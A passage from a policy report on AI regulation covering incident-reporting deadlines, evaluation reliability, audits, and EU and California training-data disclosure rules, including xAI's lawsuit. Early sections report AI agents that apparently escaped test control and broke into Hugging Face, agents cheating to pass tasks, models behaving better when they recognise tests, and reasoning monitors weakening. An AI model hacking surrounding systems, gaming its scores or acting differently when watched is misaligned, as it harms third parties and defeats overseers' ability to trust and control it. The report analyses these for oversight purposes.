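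Even a broad reporting duty would have left regulators little or no time to act. Suppose OpenAI had recognised a reportable loss of control on 5 July, when it found its software service under someone else's control. Under Moran's bill, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline on 8 July. Those two deadlines would have given a regulator one to three days before the break-in to understand the report and get the tests stopped.

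OpenAI's own staff were therefore best placed to stop the attack. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but it did not run this software on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI tried the software on an attack it already understood. Still, a legal duty to monitor internal tests would have addressed the problem more directly than a duty to report the attack afterwards.

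### How evaluations can mislead

A regulator that obtains every test result still has to work out what the results mean, which is difficult partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for human judges. These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

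Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. A good score may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested, and a regulator cannot tell how much from the score alone.

Evaluators have so far dealt with this by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI's investigators relied heavily on this reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, but it is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written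 reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading it.

A test's set-up can also greatly change its result. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The lower one is more relevant to customers and the higher one to the safety of the developer's own research, so a regulator needs to know which set-up produced the figure it receives.

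The amount of testing also matters, particularly for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who run 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Long tasks also reveal more than short ones. OpenAI found that the attack came mainly from agents that had used an exceptionally large amount of computing, more than a quick test would have allowed.

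Most of these problems make a model look safer than it is, but cheating can make it look more capable. Arnold and Llerena report that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In the Hugging Face case, many agents obtained the correct answer without solving the task, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. Anyone who saw only the scores could have overestimated the models' skill at the kind of hacking the task tested, and would have missed the much more alarming skills they used to cheat.

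Regulators should still demand evaluations. If a model breaks into a well-defended system in a test and the records show how it did so, the regulator knows the model has that ability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Regulators should give more weight to evidence that a model is dangerous than to evidence that it is safe, and should ask for the full records as well as the scores.

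### How do the safety frameworks score?

Researchers outside government have begun to grade developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify acceptable risk or specify the level of capability at which the company would pause development.

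These scores do not measure compliance with the law. The EU's Code allows developers to express risk in words, and according to an analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A framework that scored 8% might therefore be lawful in California. The scores are also based on what a company has written, and its actual practice may be better or worse.

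Developers can also weaken their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades nine leading companies twice a year. In its latest index, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Outsiders can spot such changes by comparing published versions, but they can seldom tell whether a company kept its promises, as the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI showed.

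### Compute records, evaluators inside companies and outside auditors

The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about compute and evaluation results. The compute claims are probably easier to verify. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but its cloud provider's bills show that it rented 20,000 H100 chips for a month, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra compute may have gone into failed experiments or other models, but the AI Office would know to ask about the difference.

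Cloud companies already keep such records for billing, so checking them would cost little. A developer with its own data centres would have to keep logs that it could not easily alter. Developers may object that the records reveal their research plans, which is a good reason to show them only to the regulator. The records would not show how dangerous a model is. In July, for example, they would have shown OpenAI running ordinary tests.

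Another proposal is to station independent evaluators inside companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included it in a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The US nuclear regulator similarly keeps resident inspectors at power plants. A resident evaluator at OpenAI could have asked on 27 June why a test that was probing the company's network should continue. But evaluators who work beside the same people every day may come to share their assumptions, and may hope for a job at the company. Nuclear regulators reduce this risk by rotating inspectors between plants, but that requires a large staff, which the AI Office lacks.

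Using outside auditors requires fewer permanent staff, and American policymakers have taken this remedy further than any other. The six companies in the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of large developers. An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor may look at. An auditor would have found no sign of the July attack by reading only OpenAI's safety framework, but could have learned from a list of all internal tests and their monitoring that the hacking tests ran without the software that reads models' reasoning.

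Developers have reason to worry about cost, especially if several governments each demand their own audit. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports instead of a rushed assessment before every release, and a brief notice after an incident, with details once the company has dealt with it. The public cost would be modest. If 160 staff at the AI Office cost €150,000 each a year, the annual total would be €24 million, about the cost of renting the chips for two training runs at the EU's threshold.

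The need for secrecy is a more difficult objection. Test records can contain working attack methods as well as trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them from every developer would become a target for hackers. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers without taking copies. Arnold and Llerena add that governments need to share some of what they learn. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed agreements to protect it.

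The most important objection is that the checkers may not be independent, because developers usually choose them. After the incident, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published their own report, which is more than most companies allow. But they could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI could have chosen other investigators.

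Evidence from another industry suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can badly distort results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

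AI audits involve more judgement than measuring smoke from a chimney, so the effect might be smaller. The design would still be easy to copy. Governments could charge large developers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, assign the auditors to developers at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

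## What must developers disclose about training data?

The EU and California both require developers to publish an account of what they trained on, although most of the other records an auditor would examine stay private. The EU duty applies to every general-purpose model, including open-weight ones, and California's applies to nearly all generative AI offered to the public. Neither law requires developers to list individual songs, books or photographs.

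### Who needs this information?

Copyright holders need to know whether, where and when a developer copied their work. EU copyright law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not expressly opted out. A songwriter who opted out in June 2025 may therefore have a claim over copying in July but not over copying in May.

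A claim may not get that far without evidence of copying. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The court does not have to follow this advice.

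People whose personal data may be in the training set need to know whether the developer used their posts, emails or chatbot conversations, and which service it took them from, so they know where to send a request or objection under data-protection law.

Researchers and business customers mostly want to know the proportions of different kinds of training data. The software firm behind the hospital chatbot would want to know how much medical text the model learned from, how old it was and whether it was in the patients' languages. A researcher would also want to know whether the training data included common test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. A songwriter could search a long list of websites for her own name, but the software firm would find very little of the information it needs there.

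### The EU template: general information

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, using a template from the AI Office. The template is mandatory, while signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers material used at every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It excludes documents that a model only retrieves while answering a question. If a chatbot finds a song's lyrics through a web search and repeats them, the developer does not have to report that source.

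In the first part of the template, the developer identifies itself, the model and any earlier model it modified. It then ticks a size range for each type of data:

| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

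These ranges are broad. A developer that trained on two billion tokens of text would tick the same box as one that trained on nine trillion.

The developer also describes the data's languages and types of content, such as press articles or music recordings, and gives the date of the newest data. It should mention national or demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available and relevant. The Commission treats the exact mix of sources as commercially sensitive and does not require developers to disclose it. The hospital's software firm could therefore learn that the data included French scientific text, but not how much.

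### Which sources must a developer name?

The second part of the template deals with sources, and the required detail depends on how the developer got the data.

Developers must name and link to each "large" publicly available dataset they used. Publicly available datasets are compiled by a third party and free for anyone to download, such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the developer used for any one type of data, so at most 33 can qualify for each type. Developers measure this share after filtering and may not split a dataset to get below the threshold.

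A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books, at about 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

A developer that has licensed data from rights holders or their representatives reports only that fact and the types of data involved. The Commission's reason is that the rights holders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning works for a large record company, but a songwriter may not know what her publisher or collecting society (the body that licenses songs for its members) has signed on her behalf. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the developer names the main ones only if they are publicly known, and describes the rest.

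The rules are stricter for web pages that the developer collected itself or had someone collect for it. The developer must name its crawlers (the programs that visit and copy pages) and explain their purpose and how they treated paywalls and opt-outs. It must also give the months of collection and describe the kinds of site crawled.

The developer then lists the top 10% of domain names, such as example.com, ranked by how much content it took from each. A developer that scraped two million domains would list 200,000. Large sites supply most of the content, so the list could account for much of the data, but it would probably not include a songwriter's own small website. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

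This rule does not cover pages from someone else's public archive. A developer that got the same two million sites from Common Crawl would name the archive but list no domains. A site's owner can search Common Crawl's public index for their pages but cannot tell whether the developer's filters kept them.

The remaining sources are:

- user data, where the developer states whether it trained on conversations with its AI models or on data from its other services, and describes those services;
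- synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models, where the developer names any general-purpose model on the market that it used and describes any others;
- everything else, such as books the developer scanned itself or answers it paid people to write.

Without the entry on synthetic data, a developer could train a large model on scraped songs, distill it by training a smaller model on its output, and report only the second step.

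### Opt-outs, illegal content and deadlines

In the third part, the developer describes how it identified and respected opt-outs from text and data mining, including any that applied to datasets it got from others. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, for example with keyword filters or lists of blocked sites. The Commission specifically mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyright material.

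Small and medium-sized firms need list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The cap applies to any such firm that scraped more than 20,000 domains, so one that scraped two million would name only 0.05% of them. The rest of the template applies to these firms in full.

A developer must publish the summary on its website by the day the model goes on the EU market, and alongside the model everywhere the developer distributes it. If the developer trains the model on more data that changes the summary, it must publish an updated version every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

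Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as for the other duties. They may leave gaps where information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must state and justify these gaps.

### What regulators and customers receive

The public summary is one of three accounts of training data under the AI Act. The technical documentation that developers keep for regulators contains a more detailed account. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, this account includes the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It would be more useful to a researcher than the public summary, but the authorities must keep it confidential.

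Companies that build on the model receive the third account. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, it covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it. The annex does not include bias checks or the number of data points, so the hospital's software firm may have to negotiate for them. Developers covered by the open-source exemption have to provide only the public summary.

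### The copyright policy

Article 53 separately requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, especially with opt-outs. This policy governs how a developer collects data in future, while the training-data summary describes what it has already done. Developers do not have to publish the policy, though the Code of Practice encourages signatories to publish a summary of it.

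The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains five measures. Signatories must set out their copyright policy in a single document and put named people or teams in charge of it. Their crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Signatories must also follow rights holders' opt-outs, take proportionate steps to stop models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain. Following these measures does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

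The measure on opt-outs relies mainly on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. This works for a newspaper, which controls the site where its articles appear, but a songwriter can't add the file to other people's lyrics and video sites that carry her songs. The Code therefore also requires signatories to respect other machine-readable signals, such as labels inside an audio file, if a standards body has adopted them or if they are widely used and the parties have agreed on them in EU-level talks.

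The Commission has consulted on which signals should qualify. It plans to publish a list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. In October 2026, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed an EU register of opt-outs, which would help songwriters in particular if registering a song once covered every copy, wherever it appears.

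### What could a songwriter learn from a summary?

Suppose a fictional company, Northlight, releases a model called Lark 2 in the EU in May 2026. Lark 2 writes text, holds spoken conversations and composes music. A songwriter in Lisbon wants to know whether Northlight trained the model on her songs. She publishes her lyrics on a small website, where she opted out through robots.txt in June 2025. A large lyrics site also carries them.

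| Part of the template | Northlight's entry | What the songwriter can learn |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, including lyrics; 10,000 to 1 million hours of audio, including music; Portuguese among the languages | Northlight used lyrics and music, but she cannot tell whose |
| Public datasets | Two named web archives; smaller unnamed collections, "including poetry and lyrics" | She can search the archives for her site, but not the unnamed collections |
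| Licensed data | Yes, for text and audio | Some rights holders made a deal; she must ask her publisher and collecting society whether it covered her |
| Other private data | Audio from data brokers, partly under copyright | Nothing about her own recordings |
| Scraped websites | LarkBot, January 2024 to March 2026; 200,000 domains listed out of two million | The large lyrics site is on the list and her own is not |
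| User data | Conversations with Lark 1 | Northlight may have her lyrics if a user pasted them into a chat |
| Synthetic data | Output of Lark 1 | She should read the summary for Lark 1 too |
| Opt-outs | LarkBot follows robots.txt | LarkBot should have avoided her site from June 2025, but could have copied it earlier |
| Illegal content | Blocks known piracy sites and filters out abuse material | Northlight should not have scraped her songs from the blocked sites |

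Her best lead is the lyrics site. Northlight took a lot of material from it, so her lyrics were probably among the pages it copied, though LarkBot may have missed those pages or a filter may have removed them. She also cannot tell from this whether any copying happened before or after her opt-out, because the collection period runs from well before it to well after it. The file on her own website could not keep LarkBot off the lyrics site.

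She cannot find out whether Northlight used a particular song or recording. The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the template properly, but it does not investigate individual works. If Northlight has signed the Code, she can send it a substantiated complaint about a broken commitment, and the company must respond within a reasonable time. Otherwise, she can write to the company and hope for an answer, or ask a court to order disclosure.

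Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their exact mix of data secret, because rivals could copy it. Their case is much weaker when a website's owner asks about that one site, because the owner can often see from the site's logs that a crawler visited, and an answer would reveal little to a competitor. The Commission's template only recommends that developers answer such requests. Requiring them to answer would improve it considerably, if the Act's wording allows it.

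In March 2026 the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). However, only the European Commission can propose such a law.

### California's AB 2013

The California legislature's analysis of its training-data bill said the law would help consumers compare AI systems and judge how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Copyright is only one of the topics developers must cover in their disclosures.

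The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets online. It must include twelve items, which fall into three groups:

- where the data came from: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and when it first used them;
- what they contain: the number and types of data points, and whether there is any material under copyright, trademark or patent, any personal information or any aggregate consumer information;
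- how the developer used them: how they serve the system's purpose, how it cleaned or changed them and why, and whether it used synthetic data.

Goodwin (2025), a law firm, reads "data" broadly here, as covering anything from raw facts to whole creative works.

The law covers systems and substantial updates released since 1 January 2022 if Californians can use them, whether or not they pay. Developers had to post the information by 1 January 2026 and must do so again before each new release or substantial update. The law has no compute or revenue threshold. Fine-tuning can also make a company a developer, far more easily than under the EU's one-third rule. If the software firm in the hospital example fine-tuned its rented model and offered the chatbot to patients in California, it would probably have to publish a summary of its own training data. The law would not cover a tool only for the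 hospital's medical staff, because its definition of "members of the public" excludes them.

The act exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and those built for national security or defence and available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for open-source models or trade secrets, and xAI has challenged it in court.

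Readers will learn little from some of the required answers. Almost any dataset scraped from the web contains copyright material, so it does not help a songwriter to learn that a developer answered "yes" when asked whether its data includes any. Developers can give the number of data points in general ranges, and the act does not define "high-level" or require a list of websites. Northlight could probably comply without naming the lyrics site, although it would have to identify the sources or owners of its datasets in some way.

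The act does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unfair business practice. Under that law, the attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue only if they have lost money or property, which would be hard to show when the complaint is that a developer failed to post a web page.

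| | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones | Developers of generative AI systems for the public, of any size |
| Older models | On the market before August 2025: by 2 August 2027 | Released since January 2022: by 1 January 2026 |
| Public datasets | Name each one above 3% of its type | Give sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
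| Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for which types of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains; fewer for small firms | No list of domains |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Synthetic data | Name the models that produced it, if on the market | Whether the developer used it |
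| Copyright opt-outs | Describe how the developer respected them | Nothing required |
| Updates | Every six months if new training data changes the summary, or sooner if the change is significant | Before each new release or substantial update |
| Enforcement | AI Office, with fines | No enforcer named; probably the Unfair Competition Law |

The EU template is much better for tracing a work, because only it produces a list of websites. California's law applies to more companies and includes a direct question about personal information. It does not mention opt-outs because US copyright law has no equivalent of the EU's opt-out system. Instead, American courts decide whether a particular use of a work for training is "fair use".

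### Federal proposals in the United States

No federal statute requires developers to disclose their training data, but senators have proposed two approaches. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright holders subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had used their work. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. The TRAIN Act would suit the songwriter better because she could ask about her own songs. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them by then.

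### The United Kingdom

The UK does not appear to have a comparable duty either. In 2025, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to add one to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act, and the House of Commons rejected it each time. The act instead required the government to report on copyright and AI, including on how developers should disclose their use of copyright works. In that report, published in March 2026, the government dropped its earlier preference for an EU-style copyright exception with an opt-out. It planned to develop best practice on transparency with industry before deciding whether to legislate. Rights holders in the UK can still read the summaries that developers publish for the EU.

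## Does training-data disclosure achieve its aims?

Public accounts of training data have so far given copyright holders almost nothing they can use in a dispute, and researchers much less than they need. They have been slightly more useful on privacy. California's disclosure duties took effect only in January 2026, and the Commission could not enforce the EU's until that August, but OpenAI and several smaller developers have already published enough to judge the early results.

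### The first EU summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) tried to find every summary that developers had published by January 2026. They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, searching the web and checking model pages, legal pages and technical reports, and found none. They then used a European index of open-source models to identify other developers. In total they found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the EU template but did not mention the AI Act.

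They graded these five documents by splitting the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given its contact details. One evaluator scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, giving more weight to the important questions, and a second checked the scores. The "transparency" score measures whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" score measures whether readers can find and understand them.

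| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft left out whole sections of its training-data summary for Phi-4 and answered one question by saying it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft does not have to publish a summary for Phi-4 until August 2027, though, because the model came out before August 2025.

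The other scores show that a small organisation can fill in the template well, but they are weaker evidence that the completed summary helps anyone. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The evaluators also judged only the documents, so a false but well-written summary could have scored highly.

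### What OpenAI published when enforcement began

The template requires a summary by the day of release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, 97 days after the model went on the EU market and four days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The summary for OpenAI's next major model, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was on time, dated 2 September, the day before release.

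For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticks the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. On the template's question about whether it has licensed data from rights holders, it ticks "Other" instead of "yes" or "no", and explains that its partnerships may include access to archives.

The biggest gap is in the entry on scraped websites. The template calls for the top 10% of domain names, but OpenAI names none. It lists only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", in the same words it used for GPT-5.5. This does not seem to satisfy the template, and the AI Office could notice the problem without testing a model.

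OpenAI says the crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company did not exist until December 2015. Someone else presumably collected the oldest pages, and OpenAI does not say who. Website owners could not have blocked GPTBot by name until OpenAI announced it in 2023. OpenAI says it also applies opt-outs to public datasets where it can, which might remove some of the older pages.

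A few entries are informative. OpenAI discloses that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings, and links to the controls. It also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data.

### California's disclosures are vaguer still

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words and names no dataset. OpenAI says only that its data "may" include copyrighted material and personal information. The company also says it began collecting data in about 2018, five years later than the date in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra.

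Anthropic's first filing was similarly broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) at least addresses the law's topics one at a time, but it describes the company's data sources only as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". xAI put its disclosure inside its safety framework, where few people would look for it.

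These early filings matter because other companies will probably copy them. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the largest ones would do. The law does not define "high-level summary", and LawAI, a research institute, noted in January 2026 that the attorney general had not issued guidance. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California's justice department had already asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

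### Is the industry becoming more open?

The best long-running measure suggests that training-data disclosure is not achieving its aims. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their leading models, in 15 areas from data acquisition to monitoring after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December, reports an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was again among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

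Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new questions, including some on data acquisition, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers' own efforts had also raised the 2024 average. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that during scoring, developers released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not previously made public.

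Training data was a weak area in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, including 2024, when overall scores rose. Among the six developers scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. The 2025 edition shows that developers were not becoming more open about data by choice. It came out before California's law took effect, so it cannot be used to judge whether the law has helped.

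### Copyright, privacy, research and safety

The songwriter in the earlier example could not confirm that the fictional Northlight had copied a particular song, but its list of domains gave her a good lead. OpenAI's real summary lists no domains, so she would learn from it only that she should search Common Crawl.

Rights holders who are already suing can often learn more from the court case than from public disclosure. American judges have let plaintiffs' lawyers inspect training data under confidentiality orders, as in a case that authors brought against OpenAI. Public disclosure would be most useful earlier, when rights holders are deciding whether to sue and whom, but at present it fails to help them at that stage.

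How much disclosure helps with privacy depends on where a person's data came from. A ChatGPT user can learn from OpenAI's EU summary that the company may train on their conversations, and can follow the link to opt out. A person whose name and illness appear on an old web forum learns nothing from either summary. Asking the company directly may not help. Researchers at two Californian universities sent personal-data requests to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others, and none of the replies addressed the request for training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. Enforcing the existing right to ask would help this person more than a longer public summary would.

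Researchers want to know what a model learned from and how the developer chose it. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because it would not show the decisions behind them. For example, Orr cites research suggesting that common methods for deciding which pages to crawl first favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A researcher could see this imbalance in a list of domains without knowing whether the developer intended it, overlooked it or tried to correct it.

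Orr is right about research, but the argument does not apply to copyright. The songwriter needs to know whether Northlight copied her lyrics, not why it chose them, and a plain list would be the best thing the company could give her.

Current disclosures do least for safety. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers and two advocacy groups argued in a brief that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. They warned that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions. An evaluator would want to know whether this happened and whether the developer trained the model on laboratory methods for making dangerous viruses, but neither law specifically requires developers to publish either fact. It would be better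 for developers to tell a regulator privately about training on virus methods, since publishing this could also help someone choose a model for an attack.

### Are data sources trade secrets?

Developers defend secrecy mainly by arguing that rivals would copy their data. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of legal data. Most developers would think to collect judgments from court websites, but one might also use less obvious sources, such as the free legal site Justia, and so train a better model. If it had to name those sources, its competitors could collect the same material. xAI makes the same argument about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them.

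The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a good moral objection but a weaker legal one, because a shop's list of suppliers can be a trade secret even though the shop does not own the suppliers. Courts have also held that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret.

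A better reply is that disclosure can leave out the details that are valuable to rivals. A rival gains very little from learning that a developer used Common Crawl, which nearly everyone in the industry knows about. It would gain much more from learning the exact proportion of data from each source, which the EU template lets developers keep secret, or how the developer filters out bad pages.

Copyright lawsuits also give developers an incentive to disclose as little as possible, as Orr notes, though developers mention this reason less often. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books, so a list of sources could be very expensive. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were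 in the training data. The representative pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with rights holders, including a contract with The Associated Press.

The fear of lawsuits is a poor argument against disclosure, though it is understandable, because even a developer that wins must pay its lawyers. A developer whose copying was lawful has a defence, and helping owners find out about unlawful copying is one of the purposes of the EU rule. Licensing deals also don't replace disclosure for a songwriter who has no publisher large enough to negotiate one.

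### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case continued, and made three constitutional arguments.

xAI first argues that forcing a company to publish a trade secret is a taking of property, because the secret's whole value lies in keeping others out. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protects trade secrets. But in the same decision, the Court found no taking where a company had handed over its data knowing that the government might disclose it. xAI can answer that it built its first models before California passed AB 2013 in 2024, but that answer does not apply to its later models.

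xAI's second argument is that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Much depends on which test the court uses. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and laws seldom survive. Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. Courts apply an easier test to some purely factual disclosures about products. The third argument is that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

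Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The Justia example has this problem because it describes what some developer might do rather than a secret that xAI would have to reveal.

On the free-speech claim, Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to the order reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training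 Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

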